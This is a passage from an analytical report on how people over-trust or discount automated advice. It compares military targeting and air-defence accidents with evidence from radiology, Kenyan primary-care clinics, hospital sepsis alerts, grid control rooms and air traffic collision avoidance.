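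Cox also describes an error of the opposite kind on the same morning. Commander David Carlson, on the nearby frigate USS Sides, saw the plane climbing steadily and correctly judged it to be an airliner. Telling the Vincennes might have corrected its crew's mistake, but he didn't because he assumed that Aegis gave them a better picture than his.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first told the public that the plane was diving and outside its normal corridor. The tapes made it possible to correct this false account, but few military decisions leave such a complete record.

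### Patriot missiles in 2003

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The battery's software had wrongly classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and the operators trusted it. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the classification criteria covered many such missiles from around the world and were broad enough to fit a plane descending to land.

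Several safeguards failed at once, much as Perrow's theory would predict. The Tornado's identification equipment probably had a power fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery hadn't loaded the codes for another identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it had to reach its headquarters through a neighbouring battery. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

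In April another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, which the software had misclassified as a ballistic missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre all made the same mistake. Their agreement would have been weak evidence that the target was a missile if they relied on similar automated classifications.

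The rarity of real targets made the problem worse. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements with enemy missiles during a month in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The two mistaken engagements amounted to only one for every 20,500 sorties, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) points out that they were also 2 of the 11 engagements by US units, or 18 per cent. When threats are this rare, even a tiny error rate can make a large share of the alarms false. Yet ignoring the alarms wasn't safe, because the other nine engagements were against real missiles.

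The crews had learned to trust the system. Hawley, who led a US Army study of the accidents, found that earlier tests had shown that the software tended to misclassify aircraft, but the operators' training did not cover this. They practised routines more than judgement, in a culture that encouraged "trusting the system without question". According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft.

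The Defense Science Board thought largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack, but not skies full of friendly aircraft. This is a problem of scope in CSET's sense, because the Army was using the system in conditions that didn't fit its design and training. The Board recommended giving operators more control, and Hawley quotes its call for training with "unbriefed surprises". The Board's full report and the Army inquiries that Hawley drew on are still classified.

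### Why a general rule about trust would not have worked

Telling every crew to trust its screens more might have saved the airliner, but it would also have made the loss of the Tornado more likely. Telling crews to trust their screens less would have had the opposite effect.

Both crews needed a quick way to check one belief. On the Vincennes, the belief was that the plane was descending, and the inquiry recommended an option to show altitude on the large displays. In Kuwait, a link to other units might have shown that the supposed missile was a returning aircraft. Aegis and Patriot both predate modern machine learning, so these cases are better evidence of how crews act under pressure than of how newer models fail.

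Both crews also believed they were defending themselves and that waiting could kill them. The officers who approved the school in Minab as a target faced a deadline, but the building posed no immediate threat to them.

### Targeting, logistics and three civilian tasks

The table compares targeting with military logistics and three civilian tasks. Its entries are broad judgements, and individual cases vary.

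| Feature | Targeting | Military logistics | Hospital diagnosis | Grid control | Bail decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Expected | Occasional in peacetime, likelier in war | Rare | Rare, apart from sabotage and cyber attacks | Some people hide facts |
| Similar past cases | Few, and wars differ | Many in peacetime | Many for common diseases | Many for normal running, few for large failures | Many |
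| Ground truth | Often missing or biased | Usually clear and fairly prompt | Often available, sometimes late | Usually prompt | Missing for people kept in jail |
| Can people undo a mistake? | Rarely | Usually | Sometimes | Often, but a blackout can kill | Partly; release does not restore lost time or a lost job |
| Rank and orders | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Moderate, with fixed procedures | Weak; judges decide independently |
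| Outside tests | Rare | Possible for routine work | Common | Possible, within security limits | Possible, unless the tool is proprietary |
| Time available | Seconds to months | Hours to months | Minutes to weeks | Seconds to days | Often minutes |
| Stability of the goal | Can change overnight | Mostly stable | Mostly stable | Stable | Stable in law, though judges weigh risks differently |

Of the features that set military decisions apart, rank is the only one that logistics clearly shares with targeting. An army might, for example, use software to predict when a lorry's gearbox will fail. Gearboxes wear out according to physical laws, and an army may have thousands of them. A mechanic who opens one can see whether the prediction was right, and replacing a sound one by mistake wastes money but does not kill anyone. The army could also share its repair records with outside researchers without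 revealing how it chooses targets. Evidence from a power company that maintains turbines is therefore likely to be a better guide to this software than evidence from an intelligence cell.

"Military" is too coarse a category for deciding which findings apply, because tasks on the same base can differ in the two things Goldfarb and Lindsay think AI depends on, good data and clear judgement. Gearbox repair has both, while a search for hidden commanders may have neither.

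Civilian work varies just as much. A grid operator facing a spreading blackout has only minutes to act and may never have seen one before. In those respects, the job is more like air defence than the operator's routine work.

War can also change the conditions a model was built for. A model that forecasts fuel use from years of exercises may fail in the first week of fighting, when units drive further, lose vehicles and detour around broken bridges. The enemy then has a reason to attack the depots and falsify the data. A supply officer who has learned over several quiet years that the forecasts are nearly always right will suddenly have to doubt them.

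## Which findings hold in health care

Doctors can often find out later whether a diagnosis was right, and hospitals can give a tool to randomly chosen staff or patients and compare the results. Researchers studying clinicians have therefore measured effects that the military experiments leave uncertain, including how much accuracy people lose by doubting good advice and whether a tool changes patient outcomes.

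### Wrong advice about scans

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. For each one, the radiologists saw a rating that they believed came from an AI system, then gave their own rating on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

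| Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong | Correct overall (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column applies the published rates to the 40 later mammograms. Copying every suggestion would have scored 70 per cent, and only the most experienced group did better, by a small margin. The other two groups misread most of the images that came with wrong advice and about a fifth of those that came with correct advice.

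These figures probably overstate the danger in an ordinary clinic. *Augmentation or erosion* notes that the AI was simulated and had a high error rate. A wrong rating also doesn't always change a patient's care. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation that gives trainee radiologists wrong advice, groups ratings by what they mean for the patient: 1 and 2 are benign, 3 is uncertain, and 4 and 5 suggest cancer. Under this grouping, confusing a 4 with a 5 would not count as a mistake.

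All of Dratsch's radiologists had advice on every image, so the experiment can't show how many mistakes they would have made alone. That baseline matters when judging the effect of a real system. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), 69 physicians were less accurate on the cases that the AI got wrong even when they saw no AI advice. Those cases were harder, so blaming the advice for every error on them would exaggerate automation bias.

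*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers assessed 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. On some scans the AI marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm (a dangerous bulge in an artery). Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable 63 per cent of the time when working alone but only 23 per cent with the AI. The rate fell from 60 to 47 per cent for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63 per cent for very experienced readers. These results support the idea that experience protects people from being misled by the AI, but each group contributed only 30 readings of these scans, too few to show that the protection is complete.

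The problem also occurs with chest X-rays. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after researchers had told them the system was unreliable. Language models could make the problem worse, since fluent advice may sound more certain than it is. *Augmentation or erosion* calls this plausible but reports finding no study that tested it directly.

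### Right advice that radiologists discount

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz studied the opposite error. They asked professional radiologists to estimate the probability of disease from chest X-rays, and varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The history improved their assessments. The AI's predictions did not improve them on average, a result that *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also reports.

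The researchers traced this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own, which economists call automation neglect. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same image. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* found automation neglect in its experiment too.

An example shows how the two mistakes combine. Suppose half of all patients like this one have pneumonia, and a radiologist reads the X-ray and puts the odds at 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. The AI also gives 75 per cent. If its estimate is based on completely different evidence, she should multiply the odds, which gives 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. If it is based only on the same shadow she noticed, it adds no information and she should stay at 75 per cent.

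A radiologist who always assumes independence but gives the AI half the weight it deserves multiplies her odds by the square root of 3. She ends up at about 84 per cent whether or not the AI has new information, which is too low if it does and too high if it doesn't. Telling her to trust the AI more would correct the first error but worsen the second.

Agarwal and his co-authors conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should usually assign each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist using the AI. The table uses invented numbers to show how this could work for 1,000 X-rays, of which the AI is confident about 700.

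| Who reads | 700 cases the AI finds clear | 300 cases the AI finds unclear | Correct in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 92% | 82% | 890 |
| AI alone | 97% | 70% | 889 |
| Radiologist with AI, all cases | 94% | 80% | 898 |
| AI reads clear cases, radiologist reads unclear ones | 97% | 82% | 925 |

The radiologist changes some of the AI's correct answers to wrong ones on the clear cases, and the AI misleads her on some of the unclear ones. Both kinds of error are avoided if the AI reads the 700 clear cases alone and she reads the other 300 without it. This works only if the AI can identify the cases it is likely to get right. It also means that the AI is no longer decision support for those 700 patients, because no doctor sees their X-rays.

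Radiologists' reluctance to accept AI findings may fade as they use the software. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. At first they rejected 30 per cent of the clots the software flagged, but by the second year only 12 per cent. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or started checking less carefully. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots and others almost none.

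### Breast screening in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish breast screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that the MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to reading supported by AI. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. Lund University explains that the software also marked suspicious areas on the images.

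The final report covers interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The figures for cancers found and workload come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

| | Double reading | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
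| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | Full | 44% lower |

Cutting the number of readings by 44 per cent would mean that about 880 of every 1,000 women had one reader instead of two. Even so, the AI group had an estimated 12 per cent fewer interval cancers, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The trial aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent, so it narrowly met its target, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

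The rise in the share of cancers found at screening was statistically significant but is hard to interpret, because screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Many of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The expert panel thinks they were mostly worth finding, because most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Comparing deaths between the groups would show whether finding them was beneficial, but would take much longer.

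Interval cancers are also an imperfect measure of how well the readers perform. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and could see signs of cancer in only 31 per cent. If the same was true in Sweden, more careful reading could have prevented at most about 0.55 of the 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000. Software might prevent more if it detects signs that people can't see.

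MASAI tested the scores, the marks and the new division of work together, so it can't show which helped. A radiologist who sees a score of 10 knows that the software rated the examination as suspicious before she has formed her own view. In another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and any examination that the AI scored above a threshold went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had picked it out. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than conventional reading. This method protects the readers' independence but, unlike the MASAI approach, doesn't save them any reading.

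### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, see most of the patients. Penda built AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during a visit. A green tick means it found no problem, and a yellow bell marks advice that the officer can ignore. A red warning pops up for serious problems, and the officer must acknowledge it before continuing but doesn't have to change the decision.

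*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared officers who had AI Consult with officers who did not, across 39,849 visits. Penda had in effect assigned officers to the two groups at random within each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which officers had the tool, rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, officers with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 35 per cent of visits without the tool and 29 per cent with it, and treatment errors in about 57 per cent without it and 49 per cent with it.

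OpenAI funded the study, employed seven of its 18 authors, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the notes. The raters did not know which group each officer was in, which reduces the scope for bias, but they could judge only what the officers had written down. AI Consult prompted officers to write longer notes, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

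Patients in the two groups reported similar outcomes. Eight days after the visit, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 per cent of the others said they did not feel better, a difference that could be due to chance. More than half of the patients did not answer the follow-up call.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then reported a randomised trial of a nearly identical version of the tool. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics, and its main outcome was patients' health. Most of the researchers worked for outside institutions, though some were Penda staff. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI, with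 a confidence interval from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result because the groups were spread unevenly. One clinic, for example, supplied 23 per cent of the AI patients but 9 per cent of the control patients.

Reviewers again judged that officers with the tool wrote better diagnoses and treatment plans. Plans can improve without changing patients' health, because most patients at such clinics recover whatever the officer does. If about 57 per cent of visits involve a treatment error and only 2 per cent of treatments fail within two weeks, at most 1 error in 28 leads to such a failure. At that rate, preventing errors in 7 visits out of 100 would prevent at most 2 or 3 failures per 1,000 patients. The trial was too small to confirm or rule out an effect of that size.

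Averages can also hide rare cases in which a tool matters a lot. A clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that without AI Consult she would have missed the condition of a child who may need surgery. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a study would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest effects on rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions.

Officers in the trial also left much good advice unused. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92 per cent mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers fully followed only 20 per cent, partly followed 57 per cent and ignored 23 per cent. The panel considered 72 per cent of the officers' responses unjustified. This is closer to automation neglect than to automation bias, although clinicians in the earlier study complained that the tool sometimes overlooked Kenyan guidelines or recommended drugs they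 could not get.

### Alerts that staff stop reading

Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to warnings after seeing too many that are false or unimportant. Penda encountered it while designing AI Consult. Clinicians began to ignore the warnings when the threshold for a red one was too low. In one early version, acknowledging a warning triggered another check, which could produce another warning before the clinician had finished typing.

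Fixing the thresholds was not enough to get officers to resolve the warnings. In the first month of the 2025 study, officers who could see the red warnings left them unresolved in 35 to 40 per cent of visits, about as often as officers whose software hid them. That month, an infant in the AI group died after the software had issued several red warnings, including advice to give oxygen. Korom and colleagues could not tell whether the clinician saw the warnings, because the display was still unreliable.

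Penda then made the software faster, had respected colleagues coach the officers, and showed each officer how they compared with others. The share of visits with unresolved warnings fell to 20 per cent in the AI group and stayed at 40 per cent in the group without it. Officers with the tool also began to make fewer of the mistakes that triggered warnings. But their visits took a median of 16.4 minutes, compared with 13.0 for officers without it. In the later trial, which added no incentives to use the tool, the median was 11 minutes in both groups.

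The problem is harder for hospitals with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. They set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

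At the University of Michigan, about 41 of every 1,000 patients in the analysis developed sepsis. The model would have flagged 25 of them and missed 16, while also flagging about 163 patients who did not develop it. Only 13 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis, and at the best site the figure was 26 per cent. A doctor at Michigan who dismissed every alert would be right about 87 per cent of them, but would overlook all 25 patients with sepsis whom the model had flagged.

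The burden is greater for staff who want to know whom to treat now. To catch one case of sepsis that would begin within the next 12 hours, they would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts. At three minutes each, 35 alerts take an hour and three quarters. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between two ways of scoring the same model. Its alerts were right 14.5 per cent of the time if each patient counted once, but 4 per cent if each prediction counted separately. A hospital that buys the model based on the first figure may underestimate how many alerts its nurses will receive.

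Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces their number but doesn't make them more accurate. One hospital also can't simply use another's settings, because catching 60 per cent of cases required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Wong and colleagues measured the alerts but not how staff responded to them, so their study shows why people might stop reading the alerts but not how many did.

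More work per person doesn't always produce visible harm. In the study of lung clots, the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, while the time to diagnose each scan stayed stable and patients' death rate did not change. However, the death rate is an imprecise measure of reading errors, because a missed clot is not always fatal and patients die of many other things.

### Comparison with the military evidence

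Radiologists did much worse with wrong advice than the West Point cadets, who followed it about 8 per cent of the time. The tasks differed, and Dratsch's radiologists had also just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. This fits the suspicion that the cadets were careful partly because they never got used to a reliable adviser.

Clinicians' neglect of correct advice resembles what researchers found in military studies. Correct labels did not detectably help the Australian cadets, and Israeli personnel were warier of strikes when the intelligence came from AI. But only the medical studies allow researchers to measure the harm from this doubt. Agarwal and his colleagues could compare the radiologists' estimates with a reference diagnosis, and Agweyu's panel could examine each warning. The strikes in the Israeli experiment were hypothetical and had no right answer.

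Experience with sepsis alerts also suggests a possible reason why commanders reportedly ignored warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike. If most earlier warnings of this kind had turned out not to matter, ignoring another would have seemed reasonable. Hospitals can calculate what share of their alerts are justified, but the Pentagon has not published such a figure for its warnings.

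The records used to judge whether an alert was right can also be wrong in health care. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered certain tests and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders and so be counted as correct even if the patient did not have sepsis, while a patient with sepsis whom nobody treated is not counted as a miss. The researchers found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new model came into use, so the distortion was probably small. Armies face the same problem on a larger scale when they record a destroyed vehicle as a launcher because the software labelled it as one. Hospitals can use biopsies as an independent check, which armies often lack.

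No published military study resembles MASAI, which measured the effect of a whole workflow on mistakes that surfaced up to two years later. An army could run a shorter version in exercises by randomly assigning some teams to have two analysts check every image, and others to use a second analyst only when the software gives a high score.

Good results in an exercise would not guarantee good results in war, because an enemy, unlike a tumour, could learn that low-scoring images are checked only once and try to make images of its launchers score low.

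## Which findings hold in power, aviation and rail control rooms

Control-room operators supervise a process that never stops, whereas radiologists read one scan at a time. Grid operators keep the load on each power line within safe limits, air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart, and rail dispatchers route trains around delays. For long periods they only need to watch, but when something goes wrong they have to notice it and act within minutes. In 2003, for example, North American grid operators had at most 30 minutes to return the grid to a state in which it could survive the loss of any single line or power station.

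Operators can't watch thousands of readings at once, so they depend on alarms. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* compares grid alarms to the warning lights in a car. Some grid alarms show that a switch has opened or closed, and others show that a measurement has passed a set limit. Engineers wrote the rules for these alarms by hand. They also wrote the rules for conflict alerts in air traffic control, which project the paths of two aircraft and warn the controller if the aircraft will pass too close to each other. Newer assistants use machine learning to recommend what to do, but most of the evidence about how operators behave comes from the older, rule-based systems.

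### An alarm system that failed silently

On 14 August 2003 a blackout left 50 million people without power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. It began in northern Ohio, in the area of the utility FirstEnergy. Shortly after 14:14, FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled while processing a single event. The rest of the control system kept collecting accurate data, so an operator who paged through the displays could still have found a failed line. But the operators didn't know the alarms had stopped, and they took the silence to mean that the grid was sound.

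Computer staff received automatic pages when two servers failed at 14:41 and 14:54, but did not tell the operators. At 15:05 a major line touched a tree and shut down, and the grid was no longer secure. At 15:08 the computer staff restarted the main server and believed they had solved the problem, but the alarm program was still frozen. Two more lines later touched trees and shut down. The operators had about an hour to respond after the first line shut down. *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, a report by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, concludes that the spreading failures became difficult or impossible to stop at 16:05:57, when another line shut down.

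This was an error of omission. Relying on the alarms was reasonable at first, but became less so as neighbouring organisations and FirstEnergy's own field staff phoned to report problems. The operators discounted these reports because their outdated information showed no problems.

The lack of alarms was also a clue that the alarm software had failed. More than 90 minutes passed before the operators began to suspect it, and NERC notes that scores of routine alarms would normally have printed in that time. If the usual number was 40 and they arrived at random, ten minutes would pass without an alarm about 1 per cent of the time, and twenty minutes about once in 7,000. Real alarms come in bursts, which makes quiet spells more common, but 90 minutes without one should still have looked strange.

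NERC rejects the alarm processor's failure as an explanation and blames the organisations involved. FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to its lines, had no way of detecting a failed alarm system and did not routinely calculate whether the grid could survive the next fault. The regional coordinator should have provided a second check, but its analysis software wasn't working properly either. Either more sceptical operators or better tree trimming might have prevented the blackout.

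A later standard, NERC's *TOP-010-1*, requires a monitor that notifies operators when their alarm processor fails. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) adds that a stalled alarm processor must not also disable the monitor. In one solution, the alarm program sends a regular "heartbeat" signal, and a separate program warns the operators if the signal stops.

Military software could also use a heartbeat signal. An analyst who sees no yellow boxes on drone video may not know whether the model found nothing or stopped running, and the signal would show her which. It would not show her that a working model can't recognise a launcher under a net. She could learn that only from test images with known targets. Before the Minab strike, some staff reportedly believed that Maven looked for outdated intelligence, and a heartbeat signal would not have corrected that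 belief either.

### Two instructions at once

On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a rule-based system that detects nearby aircraft and, if a collision threatens, tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructs the last two minutes before the collision.

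| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:33:24 | A conflict alert warns a controller in Karlsruhe, who cannot reach Zurich by telephone |
| 21:34:49 | The Zurich controller, who is responsible for both aircraft, tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb |
| 21:35:00 | An audible conflict alert sounds in Zurich, but nobody notices |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller does not take it in |
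| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide, both descending |

The Zurich controller was working alone at two screens while technicians modified the radar system. Conflict warnings no longer appeared on his screen in the mode they were using. The system didn't indicate this and he didn't know it, so he too was relying on an alert that was no longer working.

The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction between TCAS and the controller. The cockpit recording in BFU's appendices includes "It says climb" and the reply "He is guiding us down". The crew had reason to follow the controller, because their operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. BFU found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012), an article on a pilot's own website, reports that two Japanese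 airliners had nearly collided 17 months earlier after a similar conflict.

The danger in this accident came from one crew following TCAS while the other followed the controller. The BFU believes the controller's order would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The aircraft would also have separated if both crews had obeyed TCAS. Because either instruction could have worked, neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion describes the accident well.

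Suppose that two crews each have to choose between a controller's plan and a machine's, that either plan is safe if both follow it, and that each crew independently follows the machine with probability p. The chance that they choose differently is

2p(1 − p).

If each of two crews is equally likely to follow the machine or not, they will choose differently half the time. If 90 per cent of crews follow the machine, the two will still choose differently 18 per cent of the time, and this falls to 2 per cent only when 99 per cent follow it. A rule that nearly everyone follows is therefore much safer than leaving the choice to each crew, even if individual crews have good judgement.

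Three months after the accident, BFU recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body for aviation rules, require pilots to follow TCAS whatever a controller tells them, unless following it is too dangerous. It later asked for better training and for checks that all users respond in the same way. Such habits are hard to establish. In 2011, a crew near Bern began to follow TCAS but then obeyed the controller instead, and their aircraft came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of another, according to a summary of the Swiss investigation that Squawk7777 (2013) posted on a pilots' forum.

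### False alarms in air traffic control

False alarms cause a form of alert fatigue also known as the "cry-wolf" effect, in which people become less likely to respond when an alarm sounds. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* (2007) distinguishes this from the effect of missed events, which make people less likely to trust that all is well when no alarm sounds. By that reasoning, an alarm system that rarely misses anything encourages the kind of trust that FirstEnergy's operators showed.

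Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for a cry-wolf effect in real traffic. They examined radar records for 497 conflict alerts at five control facilities and classed 47 per cent as false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to miss them, and aircraft there did not lose their required separation more often. In many cases, controllers had acted before the alert sounded.

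Air traffic controllers can usually check an alert by looking at the radar screen they are already watching. A nurse with a sepsis alert may need several minutes to assess the patient, and most patients the Epic model flagged did not have sepsis. This difference fits the idea that people neglect alerts when checking them takes a lot of effort and rarely finds a problem. But Wickens and colleagues compared only five facilities, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

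As with overrides, a count of unanswered alerts is informative only if somebody establishes which alerts needed action. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts it examined, many of which were very brief. A controller who has already turned an aircraft, or who can see that a conflict is about to resolve itself, does not need to respond.

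Air traffic controllers may have a heavier workload and poorer awareness of traffic when almost every alert is false. Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness*, studied a system covering upper airspace in West Africa. It produced 315 conflict alerts in 11 months, and experts judged 313 of them false. One cause was that the system misaligned position data from different sensors. Of 26 controllers who answered a survey, 19 reported a heavier workload and 10 reported poorer awareness of the traffic. The survey does not show whether they would miss a real conflict, and the records contain only two possibly real conflicts, which is too few to tell. A simulator study that mixed real conflicts with false alerts could test this.

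### Learned assistants for grids, railways and air traffic

Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020), researchers at the French grid operator RTE, argued in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* that the move to cleaner energy was giving operators more information, uncertainty and coordination to handle than existing monitoring tools could support. They proposed a more active kind of help, an assistant with a single interface through which the operator and the software would inform each other. In its white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), the Texas grid operator ERCOT expects machine learning to give its staff real-time recommendations and help them decide faster. Only a comparison of operators with and without the tool could confirm this.

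The European project AI4REALNET is developing assistants for power grids, railways and air traffic. Swiss Federal Railways' control system already monitors traffic and offers dispatchers alternative routes, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025). The project's grid software uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions in a simulator and learns from the results. AI4REALNET (2026) lists several such programs, along with an interface for operators and an alarm function.

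The framework paper describes an earlier design for such an alarm, which alerts the operator in advance when the software has low confidence in its action. This could direct a busy operator's attention to the cases that need it. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and that the alarm flags 100, including 15 of the wrong ones. About one in seven flagged recommendations would be wrong, so they would be worth checking. But the other 5 errors would be among the 900 unflagged recommendations, and the operator would have to check 180 of those, on average, to find one. The software's response to a fault unlike anything in the simulator could easily be one of those 5 errors, because a model can have high confidence in a wrong action when the situation is unlike those it was trained on.

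There is very little public evidence on how licensed operators behave with learned assistants, especially in working control rooms. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, reports that AI4REALNET has prepared 62 performance indicators, 12 test scenarios that include simulated cyberattacks and equipment failures, and protocols for measuring operators' workload and trust. Ratings of trust would not show whether that trust was justified. Testing that would require planting errors and comparing operators who use the software with the software alone.

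### What armies can borrow

Reliance is easier to test in control rooms than in armies, partly because electricity obeys known laws. After the 2003 blackout, investigators could calculate what would have happened under different conditions. They found, for example, that if one power station had still been running, the grid could have lost the first major line without risking overloads above its emergency limits. Nobody can do the same calculation for what would have happened if an army had left a building off its target list. Both accidents led to detailed public reports within two years, while the main Army inquiries into the Patriot accidents of 2003 remain classified.

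Published lessons do not always change practice. NERC found that the 2003 blackout involved some of the same failings as large blackouts in 1965 and 1996, including poor operator training and contact between lines and trees. Few operators experience such a rare event, and a simulator can prepare them only for failures that somebody has thought to include. In its study for the summer of 2003, FirstEnergy assumed that every line would be in service and concentrated on single failures. Operators therefore have little data on spreading blackouts, much as armed forces have little data on wars. One failure on a grid can also quickly cause others, which leaves operators little time to learn during the event.

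Aviation's experience with TCAS suggests that organisations should decide before an emergency whose instruction prevails, and tell everyone affected. Two military units that receive one plan from their software and another from headquarters could collide or fire on each other if each chose for itself which to follow. People also need to know when the software contradicts their instructions. The Zurich controller never learned that TCAS had contradicted him, and BFU recommended that aircraft send TCAS instructions to controllers automatically.

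The rule of following the machine is harder to apply outside aviation. TCAS only has to work out where two aircraft are heading, coordinates its advice to both, and has information that the controller may lack. A crew that obeys an unnecessary instruction usually just leaves its assigned altitude briefly. A targeting system has to identify an object, and an enemy may be trying to deceive it. Obeying a wrong recommendation can kill people, as happened when the Patriot crew followed the machine and shot down the British Tornado.

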